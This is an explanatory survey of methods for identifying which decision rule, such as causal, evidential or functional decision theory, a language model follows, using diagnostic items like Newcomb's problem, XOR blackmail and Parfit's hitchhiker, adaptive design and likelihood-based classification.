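# Identifying which decision rule an AI follows from its choices

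## What it means for a model to follow a decision rule

A decision rule maps a described situation to a choice, or to probabilities of choices. Two examples are "take the option with the highest expected payoff" and "take whatever comes first on the list". To identify the rule an AI system follows, a researcher presents the system with situations, records its choices and infers the rule from them. Economists have done this with human subjects for decades. It is now relevant to language models too, because people use them to negotiate, assess borrowers and plan household savings. As Buchanan and Foster point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), nobody can specify in advance what they want in every case such a model will meet, so the model decides the unspecified cases in its own way.

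Different decision rules often recommend the same act, so a model's choices can match a rule it doesn't follow. Suppose a test has 100 two-option questions, and rules A and B recommend the same option on 95 of them and opposite options on the other five. A model that matches A on 95 questions may have given the shared answer on all 95 and B's answer on the other five, in which case it matches B on all 100. Or it may have missed the shared answer on five questions and given A's answer on the five where the rules differ, in which case it matches B on only 90. Only the five questions where the rules differ can distinguish between A and B, because an answer to any other question matches both rules or neither.

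### Candidates, items and identification

An *item* is one question or choice situation that the researcher puts to the model. A *diagnostic item* is one on which at least two candidate rules predict different choices, and the *candidate set* is the list of rules the analysis can choose from. *A Random Rule Model* (2026), an economic account of choices between pairs of lotteries, uses a finite library of rules, with twelve in its application. Each rule takes a pair of lotteries and returns left, right or an abstention. When a rule abstains on an item, the model's choice is no evidence for or against that rule, so a rule that rarely makes a recommendation can get through a long test without being contradicted. The analysis can also find only rules that are in the candidate set. If the model follows a thirteenth rule, a search for the best match will still return one of the twelve.

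Two rules are *observationally equivalent* in a given design when they predict the same choices on all the data the design could produce. A rule or parameter is *identified* when unlimited data from the design would single it out. Both terms come from econometrics, where Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, found more than two dozen terms for identification. This section needs only the basic sense, which Dufour and Hsiao (2008) give in *Identification*. They call a model identifiable if no two distinct structures in it imply the same distribution of the data. Both properties depend on the design. If the five diagnostic items were removed from the test above, A and B would become observationally equivalent.

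A failure of identification is easy to confuse with a shortage of data, since both leave the researcher unable to name the rule. Suppose the test has a single diagnostic item and the model gives A's answer in six of ten tries. It may lean towards A's answer, or it may pick either with equal probability. More tries will help, because the probability is identified but poorly estimated. In the experiments in Foster's *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), the 95 per cent margin of error around a choice probability of one half was about nine percentage points with 120 replies and 4.5 with 480. If the test has no diagnostic item at all, a million more replies would give the choice probability on every item to several decimal places, but A and B would still fit equally well until the researcher added a diagnostic item.

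### Acting as if, and computing

Suppose a model makes the choice rule A predicts on every diagnostic item. A researcher might conclude that the model behaves *as if* it followed A, meaning that A describes its choices. Or she might conclude that the model *computes* A, meaning that the process that produces each answer carries out A's steps.

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, distinguished a rule that *fits* behaviour, meaning that it describes the behaviour correctly, from a rule that *guides* behaviour, meaning that it is a cause of the behaviour. In his example, boys at one Danish school learn English from an old-fashioned, Latin-style grammar, and boys at another learn it from a streamlined modern one. The two grammars generate exactly the same sentences, and the boys end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit every boy's speech, but each guides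 only the boys who learned from it. Quine kept the word "guided" for speakers who know the rule and can state it, and he distrusted talk of rules that people heed but can't put into words. He argued that for such talk to make sense, speakers who implicitly use different grammars must differ in some observable disposition other than their judgements about which sentences are well formed, since the two grammars agree on those.

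A learning agent can fit a decision rule without computing it. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied simple agents that keep a running estimate of the reward from each action and come to prefer the action with the highest estimate. In one environment, the rewards for two actions depend on the agent's choice probabilities, which the environment can predict. Action 2 always earns five points more than action 1, but both actions earn more when the agent is more likely to choose action 1. The best policy is therefore to take action 1 every time. A learner that keeps exploring and ends up with accurate estimates can settle only on action 2. Causal decision theory, which chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, also recommends action 2. But the learner has no model of causes and does not calculate causal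 expectations.

The difference shows up in prediction. An as-if claim licenses predictions on new items of the kind the researcher tested, and how far that kind extends is part of the claim. After long training, the learner of Bell and colleagues and an agent that works out causal expectations make the same choice. Describe a fresh problem of the same type to both, once, and the causal reasoner takes action 2 immediately, while the learner has no estimates yet and has to begin by trial. A claim about computation reaches further, to unfamiliar situations that feed the same calculation and to changes in a single input such as a payoff. It also needs more evidence. (If two procedures gave the same output on every possible input, the choice between them would make no difference to forecasts of choices, though it might still matter for forecasts of what retraining would do.)

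A model can also compute a rule without acting on it. Foster had models play matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by matching the other's move and the other wins by mismatching, so in equilibrium both must randomise. In all 16 of Gemma 4's replies in a sample of written reasoning, the model worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for one definite move. In one reply, it wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

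### What a choice is for a language model

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit, and a sampling step turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. In the simplest experiment the whole choice is a single token: the prompt describes options A and B and asks for the letter alone. Write $u_i(x)$ for the logit of token $i$ after prompt $x$. The probability of drawing that token is

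$$P(i \mid x, \tau) = \frac{\exp(u_i(x)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j(x)/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is the *temperature*, a setting that the experimenter can often adjust. If the logit of "A" exceeds that of "B" by 1 and no other token has any real chance, the model answers A about 73 per cent of the time at temperature 1, 88 per cent at 0.5 and 62 per cent at 2. As the temperature approaches zero it answers A every time. So a record of "73 per cent A" describes the model and the setting together.

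Buchanan and Foster show that this formula is exactly a random utility model, in which the probability of choosing an option rises with its utility relative to the other options. The logits play the role of utilities. An economist has to infer a person's utilities from their choices, but a researcher can read the logits of an open-weight model directly, because anyone can inspect its internal numbers. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the internals of their leading models hidden, so researchers have to estimate those models' probabilities from repeated samples, much as they would with human subjects.

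Many current models can also reason before answering, in which case the final letter depends on a long text the model has just sampled. The probability of a choice is then an average over all the texts the model might have written, so it can't be obtained from a single reading of the logits. Reasoning first can change behaviour a great deal. Foster told models to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other letter the rest of the time. Where the stated probabilities were unequal, the model Nemotron 3.5 Lightning chose the less likely letter in 1,450 of its immediate answers, but in only 46 of 3,840 replies when it reasoned first. A decision rule therefore belongs to a model in a particular configuration. DTBench is a benchmark of 537 questions about the kind of decision problem described below. The research organisation Epoch AI reports DTBench scores for models at their developers'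 default sampling settings and maximum reasoning effort, and those results may not hold for the same models when they answer immediately.

A person who is asked the same question twice remembers the first time and may want to be consistent or to try something else. Experimenters therefore ask many people once, or ask one person many similar questions, and must assume something about how the people or the questions resemble one another. A model in a new conversation retains nothing from the last one, so repeating a prompt yields independent draws from the same distribution. Foster collected 40 valid replies to each version of each prompt from open-weight models and ten from commercial ones. The draws are no longer independent if the model can see its earlier choices. When Foster asked six models to choose between two letters ten times in a row, each letter with probability one half, five of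 them switched letters in 80 to 99 per cent of consecutive decisions when they could see their earlier choices, whereas independent draws would switch about half the time.

Forty replies to one prompt are still evidence about only one item, and pooling replies across prompts can hide the rule. In a version of matching pennies with symmetric payoffs, Gemma 4, playing the matching side, picked the first-listed move in all 1,440 replies. Because Foster had listed each move first in half the prompts, the model chose each move exactly half the time. Someone who saw only the totals couldn't tell this rule from even randomisation, but splitting the replies by listing order reveals the difference.

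### The rules to tell apart

Researchers have tried to identify several kinds of rule in language models. A *strategy* in a repeated game maps the history of play to the next move, such as "cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move". A *preference* ranks options and usually includes a number to estimate, such as a degree of risk aversion. Choosing a portfolio with an expected return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 per cent over one with 12 and 20 puts a bound on that number but does not determine it. *Moral principles* map a dilemma to the act one ought to perform, and principles with different rationales, such as promoting welfare and keeping promises, give the same answer in most everyday cases. *Decision theories* are rules for choosing under uncertainty, and the main ones give different answers in a narrow class of problems where an act is evidence about something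 it does not cause.

The best known of these is Newcomb's problem. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A transparent box holds 1,000 dollars, and an opaque box holds either a million dollars or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, or left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing.

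In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect without communicating. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the players are psychological twins who know that they reason alike, the dilemma has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's move in place of the prediction. With the payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use, even the numbers coincide:

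| The agent's payoff in dollars | One-boxing predicted, or twin cooperates | Two-boxing predicted, or twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box, or cooperates | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Takes both boxes, or defects | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

The bottom row pays 1,000 dollars more in each column, which is the argument for two-boxing and for defecting. The argument against both choices is that agents who choose the top row nearly always end up in the left-hand column.

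Three theories turn these considerations into rules. Under all three, the agent should maximise expected value, but they differ in how it should work out what would happen if it performed act $a$. Let $V$ be the value of the outcome and $x$ what the agent has observed.

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT): choose the act with the highest expected value given that one performs it.

$$\mathrm{EDT} = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[V \mid \mathrm{Obs}=x,\ \mathrm{Act}=a]$$

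An agent that follows *causal decision theory* (CDT) chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The operator $do$ sets the act to $a$, updates whatever the act causes, and leaves everything else unchanged.

$$\mathrm{CDT} = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[V \mid do(\mathrm{Act}=a),\ \mathrm{Obs}=x]$$

An agent that follows *functional decision theory* (FDT) chooses the output of its decision function $f$ that gives the best results wherever $f is run or predicted. The agent intervenes on the output of $f$ for input $x$, so a prediction based on $f$ changes along with the act.

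$$\mathrm{FDT} = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[V \mid do(f(x)=a)]$$

Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 dollars, so an EDT agent takes one box. Under CDT, the opaque box is full with some probability $p$ that the choice cannot change. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000$p$ and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000$p$ + 1,000, so a CDT agent takes both boxes whatever $p$ is. An FDT agent gets the same figures as an EDT agent by different reasoning, and also takes one box. In the twin dilemma, a CDT agent defects, while EDT and FDT agents cooperate.

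Philosophers still dispute which answer to Newcomb's problem is right. One-boxers point out that they end up richer, and causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. Identifying which rule a model follows doesn't require settling that dispute, but it does require exact statements of the theories. Yudkowsky and Soares note that some refinements of EDT recommend two-boxing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes several formulations of CDT that make equivalent recommendations whenever a case meets their background assumptions, so ordinary test questions can show at most that a model follows some version of CDT. FDT is the least settled, because its predictions depend on which events count as depending on the agent's decision function, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet has a general method for working that out.

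All three theories agree whenever an act is correlated only with things it causes. For example, studying for an exam is correlated with passing because it helps cause passing, so all three theories recommend studying if passing is worth the effort. Most everyday decisions are like this, so a model's choices in them don't help identify which of the three theories it follows.

The formulas also take the agent's values as given. Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that their dollar figures stand for utility, but a prompt that only lists dollar payoffs doesn't specify how much the model cares about the other player. In the twin dilemma, cooperating costs the agent 1,000 dollars and gives the twin a million, whichever move the twin makes. A CDT agent will therefore cooperate if it values a dollar for its twin at more than a tenth of a cent for itself. That agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's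 problem, which has no second player to benefit, so using both problems can reveal a CDT agent that the twin dilemma alone would miss.

The two problems cannot separate EDT from FDT, because both theories recommend the same act in each. The theories are therefore observationally equivalent on this test, however many samples a researcher draws. Dufour and Hsiao count a feature as identifiable if all observationally equivalent structures share it. If a model reliably one-boxes and the only candidates are CDT, EDT and FDT, the test can still identify that the model does not follow CDT, but not that it follows EDT.

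## Designing questions on which the rules give different answers

A researcher needs problems other than Newcomb's to tell EDT from FDT. The table gives the three theories' recommendations in four problems, mostly as Yudkowsky and Soares derive them. They credit the smoking lesion to Skyrms (1980) and the hitchhiker to Parfit (1986). XOR blackmail comes from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015).

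| Item | CDT | EDT | FDT | Pairs it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | two boxes | one box | one box | CDT–EDT, CDT–FDT |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | abstain (disputed) | smoke | CDT–EDT, EDT–FDT, if EDT abstains |
| XOR blackmail | refuse | pay | refuse | CDT–EDT, EDT–FDT |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, after arrival | keep the money | keep the money | pay | CDT–FDT, EDT–FDT |

In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking, and 99 per cent of those who have it develop a fatal cancer, against 1 per cent of everyone else. Smoking itself does not cause cancer. Smoking is worth 1,000 dollars to the agent and survival is worth a million, so the payoffs and probabilities match those of Newcomb's problem, with abstaining in place of one-boxing. A CDT agent smokes, because smoking cannot give it the lesion. An EDT agent abstains, because abstaining would be evidence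 that it doesn't have the lesion. An FDT agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor models how it decides, but it smokes here, because the cancer doesn't depend on its decision function.

Philosophers dispute the EDT entry. The lesion works by making people want to smoke, and an agent can usually tell whether it wants to. Once it has noticed the desire, or "tickle", it already has that evidence of the lesion, and lighting a cigarette adds none. An EDT agent that reasons this way smokes. Ellery Eells developed this "tickle" defence, and Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, groups it with Richard Jeffrey's attempt to bring EDT's verdicts closer to CDT's by using what an agent learns while deliberating. The tickle defence is one of the refinements that make EDT recommend two-boxing, so an EDT agent that applies it throughout matches CDT on both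 items.

The forum post *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* accepts the defence for the smoking lesion but rejects it for Newcomb's problem, on the grounds that Newcomb's predictor predicts the act and not the inclination. An EDT agent that reasons this way smokes and takes one box, as an FDT agent does.

A researcher can settle the EDT prediction by stating in the item whether smoking predicts cancer among people with the same craving. If smokers and abstainers with the same craving get cancer equally often, an EDT agent smokes, as agents following the other rules do, and the item no longer distinguishes EDT from those rules. If smokers get cancer far more often even among people with the same craving, smoking is again evidence of cancer, and an EDT agent abstains. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather drop the problem. They agree with Eells that it is contrived, since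 the agent has to choose without knowing its own desires.

Soares and Fallenstein designed their blackmail problem so that the tickle defence would not apply. The agent is a program that trades shares, and it assigns a 0.4 per cent chance to a scandal that would cost it 150 million dollars. An honest researcher, who knows whether the scandal is real and can predict the agent perfectly, sends a letter asking for 100 million dollars in only two cases: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The letter explains the whole procedure. For an EDT agent holding the letter, paying means that there is no scandal and a loss of 100 million, while refusing means that there is one and a loss of 150 million. It therefore pays, however well it knows its own motives. A CDT agent refuses because paying can't undo a scandal. An FDT agent refuses because its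 decision function affects whether the letter arrives but not whether the scandal is real. Before any letter arrives, an agent that would refuse expects to lose 0.6 million dollars, and one that would pay expects to lose 100.2 million. The question distinguishes EDT from CDT and FDT only if the demand is smaller than the damage from the scandal. If the researcher asked for 160 million, an EDT agent would refuse too.

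In Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver who detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy offers a lift to the city in return for 1,000 dollars on arrival, and being left behind is as bad as losing a million dollars. Once in the city, CDT and EDT agents keep the money because they are already safe. An FDT agent pays because the driver's offer depended on a prediction of what its decision function would do on arrival. The question has to ask about the choice after arrival, because in the desert all three agents would bind themselves to pay.

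An honest or grateful agent would also pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. Yudkowsky and Soares mention these moral overtones and give a version of Newcomb's problem with the same structure but no one to thank. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, will leave the $1,000 in the other box. CDT and EDT agents take both boxes, while an FDT agent takes only the large one. Schwarz, in a critical discussion of FDT, agrees that it recommends this, so critics and defenders can agree on what an FDT agent would do while disagreeing about whether that choice is rational. If a model pays the driver but takes both transparent boxes, promise-keeping explains its choices better than FDT does.

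Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail and the hitchhiker each set one theory apart from the other two, so any two of these problems can distinguish all three theories. Asking the third is still useful because three two-option questions have eight possible answer patterns, and the theories in the table predict only three of them. A model that takes one box, pays the blackmailer and pays the driver follows none of the theories, and may just be agreeing to whatever anyone asks of it. A model that takes both boxes and pays the blackmailer could be following EDT with the tickle defence applied throughout.

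### Varying the sums and the accuracy

Newcomb's problem is famous, so a model may have seen both answers many times in training. The 2025 blog post *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reports that nine models all chose one box when asked whether they would one-box or two-box, though one needed a second prompt before it chose. EDT and FDT predict that answer, but so does the much simpler rule of saying "one-box" whenever someone mentions Newcomb's problem. Changing the numbers so that EDT and FDT recommend two-boxing would distinguish those theories from the simple rule.

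Let $A$ be the sure sum in the transparent box, $B$ the sum that the opaque box may hold, and $r$ the predictor's accuracy. For an EDT agent, one box is worth $rB$ and two boxes are worth $A + (1-r)B$. It takes one box only if

$$r > \frac{A+B}{2B}$$

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calculates that this threshold is 0.5005 with the usual sums. It is 0.55 if $B$ is ten times $A$, and about 0.9995 if $B$ is 1,001 dollars and $A$ is still 1,000 dollars. An FDT agent has the same threshold. A CDT agent always takes both boxes, while a model that has memorised one-boxing as the answer always takes one.

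| Opaque sum $B$ and accuracy $r$, with $A$ = 1,000 | One box, by EDT | Two boxes, by EDT | EDT and FDT | CDT | Memorised answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 and 0.99 | 990,000 | 11,000 | one | two | one |
| 1,001 and 0.99 | 990.99 | 1,010.01 | two | two | one |
| 2,000 and 0.6 | 1,200 | 1,800 | two | two | one |
| 2,000 and 0.9 | 1,800 | 1,200 | one | two | one |

The two items with 2,000 dollars make a good pair. They differ only in the predictor's accuracy, and that change makes an EDT agent switch from taking two boxes to taking one. In both items, the choice EDT favors has an expected payoff 600 dollars higher than the alternative, by EDT's calculation.

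The predictor accuracy at which a model switches between one box and two also helps identify its rule. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60 per cent of the time. Neal thinks that many people would still take one. With a million dollars at stake, an EDT agent would take one box at that accuracy, because its expected value is 600,000 dollars, compared with 401,000 for both. A model that takes one box at 99 per cent accuracy but both at 60 per cent changes its choice in the direction EDT predicts, but needs a more accurate predictor than EDT requires. It may be following a rule such as "trust the predictor only if it is nearly perfect".

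The hitchhiker problem also has a threshold. Suppose the driver misjudges payers and non-payers equally often, the fare is $c$, and being left behind costs $D$. An FDT agent pays on arrival only if the driver's accuracy exceeds $D/(2D-c)$. If $D$ is 1,000,000 dollars, the threshold is barely above one half for a fare of 1,000 dollars, but about 0.91 for a fare of 900,000 dollars. A model that pays 900,000 dollars to a driver who is right 60 per cent of the time is not following FDT, but it may be paying because it promised to.

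These thresholds hold only if the model believes that the stated accuracy applies to its own choice, whichever choice it makes. A predictor could be "right 99 per cent of the time" by always predicting two boxes in a crowd where 99 per cent of people take two. Taking one box would then be no evidence that the opaque box is full. Neal finds a related flaw in a published story in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out before she decides that the opaque box is empty, and even an EDT agent in her position would take both. A careful prompt states that the predictor is right about 99 in 100 of those who take one box and 99 in 100 of those who take two, and that the model has no reason to think itself an exception.

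The method of prediction can change what CDT recommends. Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate the chooser's thoughts. A simulated chooser could not tell that it was simulated, and its choice would cause the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Neal concludes that CDT would then recommend taking one box. This matters more for a language model than for a person, because anyone with the model's weights can run a copy of it on the same prompt. If CDT is meant to recommend taking both boxes, the prompt should specify a predictor that does not simulate the chooser, such as one that relies on statistics about earlier choosers.

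An informal test that a LessWrong user posted in early 2026 shows that these details can change a model's answer. The user asked seven models for their personal answers to Newcomb's problem, and all seven took one box. The user then asked whether their answers would change if the opaque box held $1,001 instead of $1 million. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to two boxes. Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 stayed with one, and Qwen3-Max declined to give a personal answer to the second question.

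At an accuracy of 0.99, EDT and FDT both prescribe switching to two boxes, as the second row of the table shows. DeepSeek assumed that accuracy, derived the 0.9995 threshold and applied it correctly. Grok calculated the same expected values, about 990 dollars for one box and 1,010 for two, but took one box, which no theory in the table recommends at that accuracy. The user still called Grok the more principled of the two, taking switching as a sign that a model had not been reasoning from principle.

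The choices of the other three models that stayed with one box are harder to interpret, because the prompt did not specify the predictor's accuracy. If the predictor is perfect, one box is worth 1,001 dollars and two are worth 1,000, so an EDT agent should stay with one box. Claude compared those two sums. Each model was also answering in a conversation that contained its first answer, so it may have stayed with one box to be consistent.

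Switching does not establish that an agent follows EDT either. The 1,001-dollar variant was first suggested as a test for people who are unsure which theory is right. Suppose an agent gives EDT a 0.2 per cent chance of being right and CDT the rest, and weights each theory's recommendation by the money at stake. At an accuracy of 0.99, it one-boxes in the standard problem because one-boxing gains 979,000 dollars under EDT and loses only 1,000 under CDT. It two-boxes with 1,001 dollars in the opaque box. The last row of the table would distinguish this agent from one that follows EDT. One-boxing there gains 600 dollars under EDT and still loses 1,000 under CDT, so even an agent that gives the two theories equal chances takes both boxes.

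The same user gave the models the smoking lesion problem, and all six that answered chose to smoke. The user tentatively concluded that the models were closest to FDT. But an EDT agent that accepts the tickle defence only for the lesion would also smoke, and would also take one box in Newcomb's problem. Asking about XOR blackmail would have distinguished this agent from an FDT agent.

### Values that mimic a decision theory

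Changing the accuracy alone doesn't remove one confound in the twin prisoner's dilemma. In the version in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a model plays against a copy of itself. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets −1 and the defector gets 2.

Let $m$ be the probability that the copy makes the same move as the model, whichever move that is. An EDT agent that cares only about its own points expects $m - (1-m) = 2m - 1$ points from cooperating and $2(1-m)$ from defecting, so it cooperates if $m$ exceeds 0.75.

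A CDT agent that cares about the copy may also cooperate. With these payoffs, it does so if it values each of the copy's points at more than half of one of its own. If the copy matches the agent's move 90 per cent of the time, a selfish EDT agent and a CDT agent that values each of the copy's points at 0.6 of its own both cooperate.

Researchers can distinguish a selfish EDT agent from an altruistic CDT agent by using an opponent whose move is unrelated to the model's own. The selfish EDT agent now defects, because its move is no longer evidence about the other player's, while the altruistic CDT agent still cooperates. The player who benefits from cooperation should stay the same, however, because a model might care more about a copy of itself than about a stranger. Researchers can keep the copy as the recipient of the points but let a coin toss decide its move, which changes only the correlation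 between the two moves.

Real agents may combine some altruism with either theory. A CDT agent's threshold stays at one half for every $m$, but an EDT agent that also values the copy's points cooperates if

$$w > \frac{3-4m}{3-2m}$$

At $m$ = 0.5, an agent following EDT cooperates only if $w$ is above one half, the same threshold as under CDT. The EDT threshold falls to one third at $m$ = 0.6 and to zero at $m$ = 0.75. An agent with $w$ = 0.4 therefore never cooperates if it follows CDT, but starts to cooperate when $m$ passes about 0.56 if it follows EDT. Cooperation at $m$ = 0.5 is a sign of altruism, while cooperation that begins only as $m$ rises is a sign of evidential or functional reasoning.

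The researcher has to state $m$, because "a copy of you" does not specify it. In one reply reproduced in the Kimi study, the model reasons that an instance with the same weights and the same prompt will make the same move, then considers that different random seeds might make the two instances independent. If the model and its copy are each known to cooperate with probability 0.9, independently of each other, they match 82 per cent of the time, which is above the 75 per cent threshold. But the copy is just as likely to cooperate whether or not the model does, so the model's move is no evidence about the copy's, and a selfish EDT agent defects. As with Newcomb's predictor, the researcher has to give the probability of a match for each move separately in the prompt.

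### Choosing items by the information they yield

A researcher can find diagnostic items by hand when there are three theories and a handful of problems. This becomes harder when there are a dozen rules, some have parameters to estimate, and the AI sometimes departs from its rule. *Economical experiments* (El-Gamal and Palfrey, 1996) gives a general procedure for experiments on strategic behaviour. The experimenter lists the candidate models of behaviour and the possible games, and assigns prior probabilities. The procedure selects the game expected to yield the most information, and the experimenter collects data until only one candidate remains plausible.

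Information here means the expected reduction in uncertainty about which rule is at work, measured in bits. Take two equally likely rules that predict "one box" with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. One answer yields, on average,

$$I = h\!\left(\frac{p_1+p_2}{2}\right) - \frac{h(p_1)+h(p_2)}{2}, \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The function $h$ measures the uncertainty of a two-way outcome. It is zero when the outcome is certain and one bit for a fair coin. The first term is the researcher's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if she knew the rule, because of the model's randomness.

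Suppose that two equally likely rules prescribe opposite choices and that an AI following either one errs 10 per cent of the time. The rules then predict a given choice with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the AI's answer yields 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about which rule it follows. If the predicted probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, the answer yields 0.81 − 0.72 = 0.09 bits, and if they are equal, it yields none.

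The gap between 0.53 and 0.09 means that the researcher needs roughly six to eight times as many answers to the second item as to the first to reach the same confidence. Each answer to the first item multiplies the odds between the rules by nine, in favour of one rule or the other. On the second, a "one box" answer multiplies the odds by only 1.5 in favour of the first rule, and a "two boxes" answer multiplies them by four in favour of the second.

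The information a question provides also depends on earlier answers. Suppose CDT, EDT and FDT are equally likely and the model makes no errors. Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail and the hitchhiker then each yield 0.92 bits as a first question. If the model takes one box in Newcomb's problem, CDT is ruled out. Repeating that problem would yield nothing, while either of the other two would yield one bit and show whether the model follows EDT or FDT.

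Adaptive designs choose each question based on the answers so far. In adaptive design optimisation, which Cavagnaro and colleagues developed, the experimenter starts with probabilities for the models and their parameters. She then presents the most useful item, observes the response, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule and uses the result to choose the next item, as *Knowing what to know* explains. *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters*, by Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, applies the same idea to measuring traits such as risk aversion, with a different sequence of questions for each participant.

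The gains with human subjects are substantial. In simulations, Chapman and colleagues' estimates were about twice as accurate as those from established methods, and in a survey of 2,000 Americans their procedure was also faster and gave more stable results. Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026), in *Active Inference with People*, needed 30 to 40 per cent fewer trials to measure participants' ability. In *Optimal design of experiments to identify latent behavioral types*, a computed design needed significantly less data to distinguish the models of behaviour than designs that experts had chosen for the same game.

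Limiting the number of questions is often less important with a language model than with people, because a model does not get tired and a researcher can test a whole grid of sums and accuracies in separate conversations. It matters more when each answer requires long, expensive reasoning. An adaptive sequence should still use a new conversation for each item, so that the model's earlier choices are not in its context.

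Computed designs have limits even when the right rule is among the candidates. *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments* notes that they help little when responses are very noisy under every design, or when a handmade design already separates the models well. Most procedures also optimize only the next question. Gautheron and colleagues note that planning whole sequences of questions would do better in the long run but is hard to compute. The scores depend on the assumed error rates. If a researcher assumes that a rule is followed 90 per cent of the time when the true figure is 60 per cent, she will overrate the questions and become confident too soon.

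The worst failures occur when the model's true rule is not among the candidates. Suppose the candidates are CDT and EDT, each with an error rate of 10 per cent, but the model has memorised the answer "one box". The standard version of Newcomb's problem scores 0.53 bits, so the procedure selects it. After ten answers of "one box", the odds favour EDT by about 3.5 billion to one. The model's answers to the version with 1,001 dollars and an accuracy of 0.99 would show that it does not follow EDT. But CDT and EDT both predict two boxes in that version, so it scores zero and the procedure never selects it.

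El-Gamal and Palfrey observe that a candidate rule with low odds in a small set will have even lower odds in a larger one, so the researcher can safely reject it. In the example, she is right to reject CDT. But the high odds for EDT show only that it fits the model's answers better than CDT does, so she can't yet conclude that the model follows EDT. She could add "always one-box" to the candidate set, which would give the 1,001-dollar item a positive score. To check for rules she has not thought of, she can reserve some questions on which all the candidates give the same answer and see whether the model gives it too.

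## Classifying a model when its answers contain errors

The simplest way to classify a model is to count how many of its choices match each candidate rule and pick the rule with the most matches. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, counted these matches for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each model chose between two options 100 times and saw both options' payoffs after every choice. One candidate rule was recency, which picks whichever option just paid more. Another was win-stay lose-shift, which repeats a choice after a positive payoff and otherwise switches.

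In one task, either A paid 6 and B nothing, or B paid 9 and A nothing. When run as ordinary chats, Gemini and GPT both matched recency and win-stay lose-shift on 100 per cent of their choices. The two rules never disagree in this task, because the option that has just paid more is always the only one that paid anything. In another task, A always paid zero, while B usually lost a point and occasionally paid 10. The results showed that the two models had been following different rules. Gemini matched recency on 96 per cent of choices and win-stay lose-shift on 27 per cent, while GPT matched recency on 56 per cent and win-stay lose-shift on 92 per cent.

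Match counts are also hard to interpret when they differ. If a model's answers match one rule on 18 of 20 items and another rule on 16, how much the gap matters depends on how often the model makes mistakes, so the analysis needs an assumption about errors.

### From matches to likelihoods

The usual starting point is a constant error rate. The model departs from its rule with the same probability $e$ on every item, and an error on one item makes an error on the next no more likely. If $m$ of $n$ answers match rule A, the likelihood of the whole record under A is

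$$L_A = (1-e)^{m}\,e^{\,n-m}$$

This is the probability that a model following A would have given exactly these answers. If the same error rate applies under both rules, the ratio of the likelihoods is

$$\frac{L_A}{L_B} = \left(\frac{1-e}{e}\right)^{m_A-m_B}$$

Items on which A and B agree cancel out of the difference, so the ratio depends only on the diagnostic items.

Suppose rules A and B give the same answer on 16 of 20 items. The model gives that answer on 15 of the 16. On the four items where the rules differ, it gives A's answer three times and B's once. It therefore matches A on 18 items and B on 16. If the error rate is 0.1 under either rule, the likelihood ratio is $9^2 = 81$ in favour of A. A researcher who thought the rules equally likely beforehand should now be about 99 per cent confident that the model follows A, provided it follows one of the two.

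She might prefer to fit a separate error rate to each rule. The best-fitting rate is the share of departures, which is 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B. The ratio is then

$$\frac{0.9^{18}\times 0.1^{2}}{0.8^{16}\times 0.2^{4}} \approx 33$$

The ratio is lower because a higher error rate makes the extra departures from B more probable. The shared items now affect the ratio too, because they help determine each error rate. If the model had given the shared answer on all 16, the ratio would have been about 89 for the same split on the other four.

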